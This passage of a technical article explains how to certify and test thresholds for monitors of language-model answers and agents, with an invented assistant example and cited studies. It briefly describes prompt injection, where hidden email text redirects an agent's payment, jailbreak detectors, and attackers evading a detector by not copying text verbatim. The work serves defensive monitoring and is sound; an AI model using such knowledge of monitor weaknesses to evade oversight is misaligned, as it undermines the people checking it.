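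Both methods kept false alarms within their guaranteed limits. They were competitive with a more complicated monitor, the e-valuator, which trains a separate estimator for each step and combines the evidence in a sequential test. One version of the e-valuator detected more wrong solutions at strict limits, but it exceeded the limits of 5% and 10% for Mistral. The simple thresholds raised correct alarms about halfway through the solution on average, earlier than the e-valuators did. As expected, conformal risk control detected more errors than the upper bound because it allowed more false alarms.

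An alarm that never goes off would satisfy a guarantee on false alarms, so the guarantee alone doesn't make an alarm useful. With a general safety classifier, the alarm's detection rate stayed below 80% on conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. On another set of harmful responses, the alarm used a classifier trained for that data and task, and its detection rate was close to 100%. The false alarm limits held in both cases.

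Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the step judge with Mistral's own token probabilities, using the lowest token log-probability in each step, which had worked best. With a limit of about 30% on false alarms, the alarm detected around half of the wrong solutions, compared with more than 90% for the step judge. So the guarantee also works for a confidence score, but the alarm misses more errors when the score is weaker.

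When the researchers limited misses instead, the miss rate also stayed within its limit. A low limit led to many false alarms, especially for Claude.

### The price of searching two thresholds

Trying several values of a single threshold needs no correction for multiple tests. A looser threshold flags everything that a stricter one does, so the true false alarm rate can only rise as the threshold loosens, and it crosses the limit only once. But two pairs of thresholds may each flag answers that the other passes, so each pair tested is another chance for a bad rule to pass the test by luck. If 100 rules exceeded the limit and each independently had a 5% chance of passing, there would be a 99.4% chance that at least one passed.

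The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing δ by the number of candidates, so each of 100 pairs has to pass at 0.05% instead of 5%. The minimum number of good cases rises accordingly. Even if a rule causes no false alarms at all, it passes only if (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, so the operator needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε).

Gao calculates that showing a rule meets a 5% limit at 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent good cases if the rule is chosen in advance. With 100 candidate pairs and a Bonferroni correction, it takes at least 149. For a 1% limit, the numbers are 299 and 757.

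These are the minimum numbers needed to certify anything. A rule that causes no false alarms in 59 cases probably misses many bad answers. The next table gives the number of false alarms each method allows under a 5% limit. The column for one rule also applies to a single threshold, because of the nesting.

| Good cases | Conformal risk control, one threshold | 95% confidence, one rule | 95% confidence, 100 pairs with Bonferroni |
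|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 0 | None can pass |
| 149 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 199 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 49 | 38 | 28 |

With 199 good cases, searching 100 pairs reduces the number of false alarms allowed from four to one. With 1,000 good cases, it reduces the number from 38 to 28. The proportional reduction gets smaller as the calibration set grows.

In a test on ST-WebAgentBench, a benchmark of tasks for web agents, Gao had only 23 independent good cases, fewer than the 29 needed to certify even a 10% limit on the false alarm rate at 95% confidence. The procedure therefore set no threshold and raised no alarms, even though the probe had an AUROC of 0.874. Gao reported that certification had failed instead of presenting the result as a false alarm rate of zero.

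If the operator can't certify a limit on false alarms, the fallback that stays within it is to flag nothing. For a limit on misses, the fallback is to flag everything. Neither is much use to the operator of the invented assistant, who would probably do better using the cheapest rule from the grid search without a guarantee.

An operator can avoid the Bonferroni correction by choosing a pair of thresholds on one set of cases and certifying only that pair on another. A fused score trained on separate cases also avoids the correction, because it leaves only one threshold to set. The drawback of certifying a single pair is that the operator has no other pair to use if it fails. Even a pair with an actual false alarm rate of 2.5%, half the limit, has only a 44% chance of passing with 199 good cases. At an actual rate of 1%, the chance is about 95%.

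### Testing the pairs in a good order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a more flexible method. For each candidate, it tests the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit. For a yes-or-no alarm, the p-value is the binomial sum given earlier. The operator then certifies candidates using a procedure that keeps the chance of certifying even one bad candidate below δ. The operator may choose among the certified candidates on the same data, for example by taking the one with the highest detection rate.

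Bonferroni is one such procedure. Fixed-order testing is another, and it is often much better. The operator orders the candidates before seeing the calibration data, ideally starting with those most likely to pass, then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because a bad candidate can be certified only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

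With two thresholds, the operator could start with a pair so strict that it flags almost nothing, then loosen the confidence and grounding thresholds in turn. The guarantee holds for any order fixed in advance, but the test stops at the first pair that fails, so a bad pair early in the order keeps it from reaching good pairs later. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points in the sequence and dividing δ among them. They also describe a method that arranges the candidate pairs in a network. Each pair starts with a share of δ, and when one passes, its share moves to its neighbours, which makes them easier to certify.

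The framework can also enforce several limits at once, such as one on false alarms and another on misses. Each candidate gets a p-value for each limit, and the test uses the largest. If a candidate breaks a limit, the largest p-value is at least as big as the one for that limit, so the candidate passes a single test with probability at most δ. This holds without dividing δ among the limits.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on an image classifier with two thresholds, one for deciding whether an image was too unlike the training data to classify and one for deciding how many possible labels to return. They set limits of 5% for wrongly rejecting a normal image and 1% for leaving out the right label. They calibrated on 8,000 labelled images, choosing from about a million pairs of thresholds. The network method met both limits and rejected more than 99% of images from a different collection.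 It broke a limit in about 10% of repeated trials, which was the chance of error the researchers had allowed, so its thresholds were no stricter than necessary.

When no good order is obvious, the operator can learn one from data. This is the idea of Pareto testing, which Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, developed for models with many settings. For an alarm, it would work like this:

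1. Split the calibration set in two.
2. On one half, measure the false alarm rate and detection rate of every pair. Discard any pair that another pair beats on both.
3. Order the remaining pairs by their p-values on that half, with the lowest first.
4. On the other half, test the pairs in this order and stop at the first failure.
5. Among the pairs that passed, use the one with the highest detection rate.

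The guarantee still holds after the search because the cases used for the tests played no part in choosing or ordering the pairs. However, only half of the cases are available for the tests. With 1,000 good cases and 100 pairs, Bonferroni allows 28 false alarms (2.8%), while the ordered test on 500 cases allows 16 (3.2%). This gain is small, and a noisy order could cancel it. With 6,480 pairs, Bonferroni allows only 22 false alarms in 1,000 cases (2.2%), while the ordered test still allows 16 in 500.

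Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues chose from 6,480 combinations of three thresholds in their own experiment on making a language model faster. The thresholds determined how much of the text the model ignored, how early it stopped and how many of its attention heads it used. On five text classification tasks, the researchers limited the loss of accuracy and looked for the setting that needed the least computation. Among the methods with a guarantee, Pareto testing found the settings that needed the least computation on every task. It did better than a version that ordered the settings by p-value without first discarding the inefficient ones. Methods that picked the best setting on the calibration data broke the accuracy limit in more than 10% of trials, the most the researchers would accept.

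The proof also covers switching at random between certified settings. If one certified pair of thresholds raises too few alarms to keep the staff busy and another raises too many, an operator could use each pair for a random share of the answers.

### A policy with two budgets

Wagner applied a certified pair of thresholds to language models that should sometimes decline to answer. The policy releases an answer only if its confidence score and its answerability score both reach their thresholds. The answerability score comes from a probe that estimates whether the question has an answer. As an alarm, this is an OR rule, because a low value on either score stops the answer. Wagner uses two scores because confidence barely separates wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions.

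Each kind of error has its own budget. The policy may answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and release at most 50% of the wrong answers to answerable ones. Within these budgets, Wagner maximises coverage, the share of right answers that the policy releases. In alarm terms, the budgets limit misses, and coverage is 1 minus the false alarm rate.

Wagner trained the scores and chose the thresholds on one part of the data, then froze both. Wagner used a second part only for certification, with an exact 95% binomial bound for each budget, so that both bounds hold together with at least 90% confidence. Wagner measured coverage on a third part, then repeated the same steps for a single threshold on each score and for a fused score. All four passed on Llama-3.1-8B.

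| Policy, Llama-3.1-8B | Right answers released, test part | Unanswerable questions answered, certification part | Wrong answers released, certification part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 5 of 16 (0.31) | 0 of 41 | 1 of 18 |
| Answerability only | 7 of 16 (0.44) | 0 of 41 | 2 of 18 |
| Two thresholds | 12 of 16 (0.75) | 0 of 41 | 3 of 18 |
| Fused score | 13 of 16 (0.81) | 0 of 41 | 3 of 18 |

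The counts of right answers are calculated from Wagner's coverage figures. When confidence was the only score, its threshold had to be very strict to keep out the unanswerable questions, so it also blocked most of the right answers. The two-threshold policy could use a more lenient confidence threshold because the other score filtered out the unanswerable questions.

These samples are small, however. The fused score's advantage over two thresholds is a single answer, and the 95% interval for 12 out of 16 runs from 48% to 93%. The policy released 3 of 18 wrong answers, or 17%, but the upper bound on that rate is 38%. Even if it had released none of the 18, the bound would have been 15%, so no score could have met a budget below 15% with this sample. The two-threshold policy could not be certified for a wrong-answer budget of 30% on any of the five models.

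At the 50% budget, the two-threshold policy passed only on Llama and on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where its coverage was 0.47. Wagner writes that no other policy passed on that Qwen model, but the detailed results show that answerability alone also passed, with a coverage of 0.35. The two-threshold policy passed on so few models partly because Wagner divided the 10% error chance between the two budgets. Dividing it is necessary for reporting both upper bounds together, but not for certifying that the policy meets both budgets. With the same counts, Angelopoulos and colleagues' rule for several limits would have certified the policy on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-3B as well.

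A different split of the data could have changed the result, so Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits for four of the models. The two-threshold policy was certified in 68 of the 100 splits for Llama, but in only 18 to 32 for each of the other three. Its average coverage for Llama was 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.16, so the main result of 0.75 came from a more favorable split than average. On the test part, no certified policy exceeded the limit on unanswerable questions, and at most 1 in 18 exceeded the limit on wrong answers. The splits reshuffle the same 300 or fewer questions per model, so they show how much the result depends on the split but not how the policy would do on other questions.

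Other questions could be much harder. The unanswerable questions in this benchmark differ in wording from the answerable ones, and a classifier using only the words separated them with an AUROC of 0.87. On the Reddit questions, where the probe was much weaker, Wagner certified a 15% limit on answering questions with false premises for four of the five models, but these policies answered only 9% to 25% of the sound questions in the test part.

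In the certification part of that experiment, Llama's policy answered none of 77 false-premise questions, which gives an upper bound of 3.8%. In the test part, it answered 7 of 91, or 7.7%. That is within the 15% limit but about twice the bound, so an operator should rely on the limit chosen in advance rather than the lower figure from a lucky sample.

Wagner prefers two thresholds to the fused score because an organisation may have to report each risk separately. But the fused score can also be certified on both risks, since the results include separate bounds for it. It lacks a separate control for each risk. If the budget for unanswerable questions changes, the operator of a two-threshold policy can adjust only one threshold, although the new pair needs its own certificate.

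### What happens without a certificate

Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, measured how often uncertified thresholds exceed a risk budget. They tested several decision models, also called System One models, and some specialised classifiers on six datasets covering harmful prompts, attacks on agents, unsafe agent behaviour and document search. The risk was the share of bad cases among those that the model let through. They tested 47 combinations of model and dataset at six budgets from 5% to 50%, for a total of 282 settings.

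One study compared three ways of choosing the threshold. The naive rule sets the threshold equal to the risk budget, so with a 15% budget, a case passes if its score is below 0.15. This would be safe if the scores were calibrated probabilities. The empirical rule picks the threshold that lets through as many good cases as possible while keeping the risk measured on the calibration set within the budget. The third method is Learn then Test, with fixed-order testing and 90% confidence.

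| Rule | Settings with a measurable risk, of 282 | Over budget on test cases | Average excess, percentage points | Largest excess, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 | 73.3 |
| Empirical | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Learn then Test | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 | 3.5 |

The empirical rule went over budget about half the time, as expected when a threshold is set right at the limit, but usually not by much. The naive rule went over less often but by much more, because it wasn't fitted to the data. On one set of harmful prompts with a budget of 15%, 60.9% of the cases that one model let through under the naive rule were harmful. The naive rule can also be too strict: for the decision model Jev on another set, it let through 69% of the harmless prompts, while Learn then Test safely let through 97%.

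The 7.8% for Learn then Test is far below the other two figures, but it is not a direct check of the 10% error chance the method allows, because the risks were estimated on test sets of 250 to 1,050 cases and are themselves uncertain. The trade-off is that the method certified no threshold in 129 of the 282 settings. It succeeded in only 10 of 47 settings with a budget of 5%, and in 36 of 47 with a budget of 50%. When it fails, the system has to take the cautious action every time, such as blocking every prompt.

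The invented operator would find this kind of limit even harder to certify. Between 44% and 67% of the test cases in these datasets were bad, but only 4% of the invented assistant's answers are unsupported, so it would meet a 5% budget without any alarm. Among the answers that the low-grounding alarm passes, 0.9% are unsupported. The operator would need more than 25,000 labelled answers to have an even chance of certifying, with 95% confidence, that this share is below 1%. A limit well above the true rate is much easier to certify. With 1,000 passed answers, the operator could very probably certify a limit of 2%.

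Better scores also make certificates easier to get. Messoudi and Mansar trained a small open decision model for 37 minutes on one GPU, using about 10,000 labelled examples from the same kinds of task. Learn then Test certified a threshold for the model in 13 of 36 settings before this training and in 31 afterwards.

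## Testing the finished rule before relying on it

After fixing the thresholds, the operator can use the test set once to measure the whole rule fairly. The operator needs this measurement even if the thresholds have a certificate, because a limit on false alarms does not determine how many bad answers the alarm catches.

### Running the test once

1. Write down what counts as a bad case, the alarm unit, the groups that will get separate results and the lowest acceptable detection rate. Set a minimum number of good and bad cases too.
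2. Freeze the scores, the rule and the thresholds, including the version of every model and the wording of every prompt.
3. Run the frozen rule once on the test cases.
4. Report the detection rate, false alarm rate and precision with intervals, per alarm unit and for each important group.
5. Run the best single-score alarm on the same cases, at the same false alarm rate.

Gao followed a similar procedure and stored a digital fingerprint of the thresholds before opening the test set, so that any later change would be visible. The freeze should also cover small details, such as whether a score equal to the threshold raises an alarm. Gao later found that the code raised an alarm in that case, although the method required a score above the threshold. Correcting this changed no results because no test score equalled a threshold, but the same correction could change many alarms for a score with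 only eight distinct values.

The operator should also keep test cases in which part of the system fails. If the grounding score times out and the assistant sends the answer anyway, that answer counts as unflagged.

Suppose the invented operator tests the low-grounding alarm on a random sample of 675 answers, of which 27 are unsupported.

| Measure (invented test) | Count | Result | 95% interval |
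|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 22 of 27 | 81% | 63% to 92% |
| False alarm rate | 52 of 648 | 8.0% | 6.2% to 10.4% |
| Precision | 22 of 74 | 30% | 21% to 41% |

These are Wilson intervals. If k of n cases meet the condition and p = k/n, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95%. The more familiar formula, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), can fail badly on small samples. If an alarm catches 27 of 27 bad answers, it gives an interval of zero width, as though the detection rate were certain to be 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) therefore recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favour Wilson for yes-or-no results.

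The Wilson formula assumes independent cases with equal weights. If several test answers share a document, the operator should resample whole documents instead, as Wang did.

Only the cases where the combined rule and a single-score alarm disagree help show which is better. Suppose the combined rule catches five unsupported answers that the single score misses, and misses one that the single score catches. If the two alarms were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time, so the test hasn't shown that the second score helps.

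The comparison should also include a trivial alarm. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a high AUROC as suspect if it exceeds that of a simple text comparison by less than 0.05. They also shuffle the test labels and check that the AUROC falls to about 0.5. This check is weak because the AUROC of any fixed score averages 0.5 on shuffled labels. Shuffling the training labels and retraining the detector is more informative, since an AUROC well above 0.5 would then point to leakage between the training and test sets.

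### Gao's four tests

Gao audited monitors in four settings, and none qualified as a valid alarm. The main monitors combined a probe with a score computed from the visible text. Gao set their thresholds with 95% confidence for false alarm budgets of 5% and 10%, and required a detection rate of at least 80% at both.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Good cases for calibration | Detection, 5% budget | False alarms, 5% budget | Detection, 10% budget | False alarms, 10% budget |
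|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a request is high-stakes (combined) | 0.957 | 69 | 64% | 0.7% | 74% | 2.3% |
| Whether the model will refuse (combined) | 0.935 | 372 | 72% | 2.4% | 78% | 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction (combined) | 0.799 | 100 | 3% | 0% | 58% | 20.0% |
| The same (probe averaged over the request) | 0.922 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task (probe) | 0.874 | 23 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

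Adding the probe helped with high-stakes requests and refusals. At the 5% budget, the text score alone detected 38% of the high-stakes requests, while the combination detected 64%. The interval for the gain runs from 15 to 43 percentage points. At the 10% budget, the gain was only 8 points and could be due to chance. Detection fell short of 80% partly because the calibration set was small. With 69 good cases, the only threshold Gao could certify for the 5% budget was the highest score among them, so the alarm hardly ever went off on good requests and missed many bad ones.

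The averaged probe on planted instructions is the clearest warning against relying on AUROC, because its AUROC was high and it still caught nothing at the 5% budget. AUROC compares the bad cases with all the good cases, but a strict alarm's threshold depends only on the few good cases with the most suspicious scores. Suppose every bad case scores above 92 of 100 good cases and below the other eight. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold at the second-highest good score, where Gao's 5% budget put it, catches nothing.

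Choosing a monitor by its AUROC can make the alarm worse. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well only in the range where at most 10% of good cases raise an alarm. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at that 10% limit on false alarms, its detection rate rose from 78% to 81% and its false alarm rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. When a version was trained for a 5% limit, detection fell from 72% to 57%.

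A separate problem was that the main monitors for planted instructions, though not the averaged probe, raised too many false alarms. Their thresholds were meant to allow a false alarm rate of 10%, but the rate on the test was 18.7% for the main probe and 20.0% for the combination. The probe's threshold was the fifth-highest score among 100 good calibration cases. If the test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms in 75 would have been 0.17%. So the calibration and test data almost certainly differed, although both came from one benchmark and one agent. Gao had used different user tasks for each set, as a sound test requires. The certificate's mathematics was correct, but it relied on the false assumption that both sets came from the same distribution.

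The gap between the target and actual false alarm rates can be as wide when an operator sets thresholds on curated examples and then monitors real users. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond AUROC* for one detector of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model break its rules. Thresholds set to give 5% false alarms on curated prompts gave 11.6% to 27.2% on real ones.

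The web-agent setting had too few independent good cases to certify any threshold, and its test set had few as well. The 2,237 scored actions in the test set came from so few task templates that they provided only 28 independent good cases. More actions from the same templates would not have added any.

Gao labels the test on planted instructions "support-insufficient" because it had two fewer bad cases than planned. Gao didn't add cases afterwards, which would have meant extending the test after seeing the result. The averaged probe still fails despite the shortage. It detected none of 38 cases, which gives an interval of 0% to 9% for its detection rate, far below 80%.

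The choice of alarm unit also had a large effect. When Gao scored one attempt per case instead of ten, the text score's detection rate at the 10% budget ranged from 5% to 94%, depending on which of the ten attempts Gao used. A result for ten attempts therefore can't be applied to a system that makes only one.

At the 5% budget, the text score's overall false alarm rate was 2.7%, but both false alarms came from tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, where the rate was 14.3% (2 in 14). The confidence interval for the Slack rate runs from about 2% to 43%, so the operator would need more Slack cases before setting a separate threshold for them.

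### Misses among the answers that pass

Reviewers who check only alarms can measure precision but not the detection rate. In the invented example, they see the 3,200 unsupported answers that the low-grounding alarm flags each day, but not the 800 among the 89,120 answers that pass. If the operator tightened the rule to flag only answers that also score as unsure, reviewers would see precision rise from 29.4% to 45.5%, but they would not see the detection rate fall from 80% to 32%.

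The remedy is to label a random sample of the answers that pass. If T is the number of unsupported answers among the alarms, N the number of answers that pass and q the share of those that are unsupported, then

detection rate = T / (T + qN).

Suppose the operator labels 500 of the 89,120 answers that raised no alarm and finds four unsupported. The estimate of q is then 0.8%, which gives a detection rate of 82%. The exact 95% interval for q runs from about 0.2% to 2%, which is roughly 190 to 1,800 missed answers a day. The detection rate could therefore be from about 64% to 94%, even if reviewers have labelled every alarm correctly.

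The usual formula for confidence intervals would give 69% to 99.5%, which is much too optimistic at the upper end. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied this problem for document searches and found that the formula's intervals often contain the true value less frequently than they should.

A larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but only slowly. With 5,000 labelled answers, including 45 unsupported ones, the detection rate would be between about 75% and 85%. Labelling them at four minutes per answer, the time Seo and colleagues' reviewers took, would take 333 hours instead of 33.

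US lawyers call such a check "elusion testing". Sidley, a law firm, describes a patent dispute over a neck-worn fan in which the plaintiff had to redo its search for relevant emails, then review a random sample of the documents that the search terms had missed or that it had set aside as irrelevant.

Medical researchers call the same problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in five. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But scaling each group up to its full size gives about 67 detected cases and 50 missed ones, so the corrected detection rate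 is 57%.

The correction is right on average but very sensitive to small counts. With two missed cases instead of five, the corrected rate would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100% because it had found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* shows how the check works on a language model. Of 300 claims that the automatic checker had accepted, a second AI judge disputed 11. A physician who could not see the checker's verdicts then reviewed those 11 and another 89 drawn at random from the remaining 289. The physician found three errors among the 11 and two among the 89. Weighting each group by its size gives a miss rate of 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%),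 whereas counting five errors in 100 would give 5%.

Because the checker had accepted 14,274 claims, even a 3.2% miss rate would mean about 452 missed errors (95 to 963). The flagged claims contained 284 real hallucinations, so the checker would have caught about 39% of all errors (23% to 75%). This comparison is rough because the physician judged whether claims were clinically correct, while the audit of flagged claims tested whether they contradicted the guidelines.

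The claims the second judge disputed were wrong 27% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

A random sample is still needed when several alarms are used. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared nine sets of decisions by people and language models about which publications to include in a review. The researchers verified only records that at least one of four original screening processes had put forward. They found 316 eligible records but acknowledge that they could not count any that all four processes had missed.

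### When the sample contains no errors

A sample without errors doesn't show that the error rate is zero. The formula behind the 59-case minimum, (1 − p)ⁿ = 5%, also gives the upper limit on the true rate p after n independent cases without an error. This limit is approximately 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 300 cases, the limit is 1%, which for the invented assistant would mean 1,000 unsupported answers a day.

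In *EverydayGPT*, Nahal (2026) reports that two annotators checked 300 answers from a small question-answering system for unsupported claims, made-up names, wrong numbers, false citations and distortions of the source. The final count was zero in every category. Nahal warns that the sample is too small to rule out rare errors, and that the questions closely matched the documents, which makes errors less likely.

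The result is weaker still for text that the language model wrote. In the full test of 500 questions, the system copied 85% of its answers from the retrieved passages and generated 7.5% with the model. If the 300 audited answers had the same mix, the model generated only about 22 of them, and finding no errors in 22 answers is still consistent with an error rate as high as about 13%.

The annotators' agreement (kappa = 0.81) is also hard to reconcile with a count of zero. Kappa can't be positive unless both annotators flagged some of the same answers, so the 0.81 may come from an earlier round of labels. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the rule of three for drug trials, advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm before trusting a count of zero.

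In the invented example, 0.9% of the answers that pass are unsupported, but a random sample of 300 would contain none of them about 7% of the time. An operator who took that result at face value would estimate a detection rate of 100%. With the 1% limit, the rate could be as low as 78%.

### Changing the rule after the test

If the alarm does badly, the operator will want to adjust a threshold and run the test again. That adjustment turns the test cases into calibration cases, so the new result will look too good.

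Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on a questionnaire score in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*. They pooled data on 44,503 people, about 10% of whom had major depression, and drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes. In each sample, they added the share of people with major depression correctly flagged to the share of people without it correctly cleared, and chose the cutoff with the highest total. They then measured that cutoff's accuracy on the same sample.

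| People in the sample | Average overstatement of the detection rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 |
| 200 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 |

The false alarm rate was off by less than one point on average, probably because each sample contained about nine times as many healthy people as people with the condition. An operator who adjusts two thresholds can choose from more combinations than Levis and colleagues had cutoffs, so the overstatement could be larger.

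A changed rule needs to be tested on fresh cases, which a running assistant produces every day. The operator can also set aside half of the test set in advance for a second attempt. Even with fresh cases, each new attempt gives an inadequate rule another chance to pass by luck, so the report on the alarm should mention the failed attempts.

Some test cases may have been used before without anyone noticing. In Gao's refusal data, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the published training set. Gao had to repeat the analysis on the other 762 to establish that the overlap made little difference. The combined monitor's detection rate at the 5% budget fell from 72% to 71%.

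### Moving the alarm to a new task

A successful test shows only that the rule works on the task that supplied the test cases. Wang also tested probes trained on FinQA on the other financial benchmark, TAT-QA, and vice versa. The two benchmarks are similar, although TAT-QA's questions are shorter and more often just require finding a figure. Switching benchmarks lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16 in either direction.

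On their own task, the probes scored 0.73 to 0.79, so a loss of that size leaves them between 0.57 and 0.72. The transferred probe usually did worse than confidence scores that needed no training on the new task. An operator who extends the assistant from, say, personnel policies to supplier contracts should therefore treat the alarm as untested on contracts. Until the team has labelled contract answers and retrained the probe, a simple confidence score may be the better choice.

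A new threshold can't repair this loss, because the problem is in the ranking. In Gao's test on planted instructions, by contrast, the thresholds produced too many false alarms, and recalibrating on matching cases might have helped. To tell the two problems apart, the operator should compare the AUROC and the false alarm rate with their earlier values.

### A checklist for another team's alarm

Someone who has to judge an alarm built by a supplier or another department often gets only an AUROC and a few percentages. *TRIAGE*, a review of how researchers evaluate medical AI, notes that papers frequently omit how they chose the threshold, how they handled missing data, how results differed between groups and where the data came from. These questions cover most of the gaps:

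1. **What is a bad case?** Check that the labellers used the definition you need. An alarm tested on false answers may perform differently on unsupported ones.
2. **What does one alarm count against?** A rate per action can't be compared with a rate per task.
3. **What are the detection and false alarm rates at the threshold you would use?** An AUROC is no substitute.
4. **How many independent good and bad cases were in the test?** Ask for counts, such as 22 of 27, and calculate the intervals yourself.
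5. **Did any test cases help to build the alarm?** Look for shared documents, conversations and task templates as well as exact duplicates.
6. **How often did the team run the test, and what did it change in between?** A threshold chosen on the test cases needs a new test.
7. **How did the team look for misses?** If it labelled only the alarms, it doesn't know the detection rate.
8. **What would the precision be at your base rate?** Recalculate it from the detection and false alarm rates.
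9. **Does the combined rule beat the best single score at the same false alarm rate?** Include answer length or another trivial score in the comparison.
10. **Where does it do worst?** Ask for results by type of document, question and user, with the number of cases in each group.
11. **How closely do the test cases resemble your traffic?** If they are artificial or come from another task, run your own test before using the alarm.

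The most useful thing to request is a file listing each test case's scores, label, sampling weight and group. With it, you can recalculate the results for your own alarm budget and base rate instead of relying on the figures the team chose to report.

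## Keeping the thresholds valid in use

A test measures the alarm's performance at one moment, but the questions, documents and models keep changing. Five kinds of change can make an old threshold behave differently.

| Change | First sign | Effect on the alarm | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of question | Some topics grow, and few calibration cases resemble them | Error rates on those topics are unknown | Label answers on the new topics |
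| New version of the assistant's model | Confidence scores move on the same questions | The confidence threshold separates different answers | Label the new model's answers and reset the threshold |
| Changed documents or retrieval | Grounding scores move for questions that use the changed files | More misses, more false alarms or both | Fix the files, then label fresh answers |
| Changed judge model | The judge gives new scores to old answers | The grounding threshold separates different answers | Rescore the calibration set |
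| Changed base rate | The number of alarms and their precision change | Detection and false alarm rates may hold, but the alarm's value changes | Check whether the alarm is still worth its cost |

A new model version may output a confidence of 95 where the old one output 85, so an alarm that fires below 90 would no longer flag those answers. The operator could move the threshold until the alarm flags the same share of answers as before. That keeps the workload steady, but the alarm may no longer catch the same share of unsupported answers.

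### The assumption behind the guarantees

The guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Conformal risk control requires the calibration and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, consider this too strong an assumption for many systems that search documents and call tools, because the documents, the tools and the users' questions all change.

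One suggested warning sign, the effective sample size, needs no labels. The operator weights each calibration case by its similarity to current traffic, then computes the effective sample size from the weights. Suppose an operator has 900 calibration answers about personnel and 100 about contracts, and today's questions are all about contracts. The effective size may then be close to 100 instead of 1,000. A low value shows that the threshold relies on few relevant cases, but a high value is less informative because the model can start giving worse answers to familiar questions.

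Collecting more cases from the old distribution doesn't make a threshold valid for the new one. Gao treats the match between calibration and deployment as a separate requirement that a larger calibration set can't guarantee. Recalibrating on current cases gives a new certificate, but each certificate covers only one threshold, so an operator who recalibrates every week at 95% confidence should expect up to two or three bad thresholds a year.

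### Frozen thresholds for tool calls

In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured how well thresholds work under drift in AI agents that call tools. For example, an agent paying an invoice fills in fields such as the account and the amount, and hidden text in an email may trick it into using an attacker's account. A detector scores each field by how much more it resembles the untrusted text than the user's request. The system allows the field if its score is at or below a threshold.

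The researchers sorted fields by role, such as "target" (for example, the recipient of a payment or message), "credential" and "content". They wanted at most 2% of target fields to be both tampered with and allowed. They then added more and more noise to the detector in nine stages, using recorded runs from four models.

| Threshold | Tampered target fields allowed | 
|---|---|
| One for all roles, frozen | Rose from 1.7% to 5.7% |
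| One per role, frozen | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| One per role, recalibrated at each stage | 0.1% to 0.5% |

The single frozen threshold stayed within the budget at only one of the nine stages. Giving each role its own threshold produced most of the improvement, and recalibration roughly halved the remaining violations at high noise.

Rahman and colleagues also measured the size of the shift using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The frozen per-role threshold exceeded 2% once the distance reached about 0.41. Its average at every noise stage was still at most 1.0%, presumably because only a few cases had shifts that large.

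They recommend recalibrating as the measured distance approaches that point. Distance alone is a weak trigger, because its correlation with the frozen per-role threshold's violations was only 0.10. Their bound is no more useful here because it adds the distance to the budget, so at a distance of 0.41 it allows a violation rate of up to 43%. A large distance is a good reason to label some new cases, but the decision about whether the threshold has failed should be based on those labels.

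Recalibration also can't improve a poor score. When attackers avoided leaving their exact text where the detector could read it, the AUROC of one overlap score fell from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than guessing. Recalibrated thresholds still kept violations below 0.1%, but only by changing or blocking 84% of the harmless fields.

Limits are also harder to certify for rare groups. Certifying a 1% limit for credential fields alone would take about 300 of them, but the six models together supplied about 91, enough for a limit of about 3%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with targets and commands. The pooled certificate limits only the average violation rate across the pool, so if credentials made up 5% of the pool, a 1% limit would allow violations in up to 20% of them.

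If 5% of the invented assistant's unsupported answers concern supplier contracts, the alarm can likewise miss every one of them and still have an overall miss rate of 20%. The operator can pool contract answers with answers on similar topics for the certificate, but should also report the contract results separately, with their counts.

### A new judge

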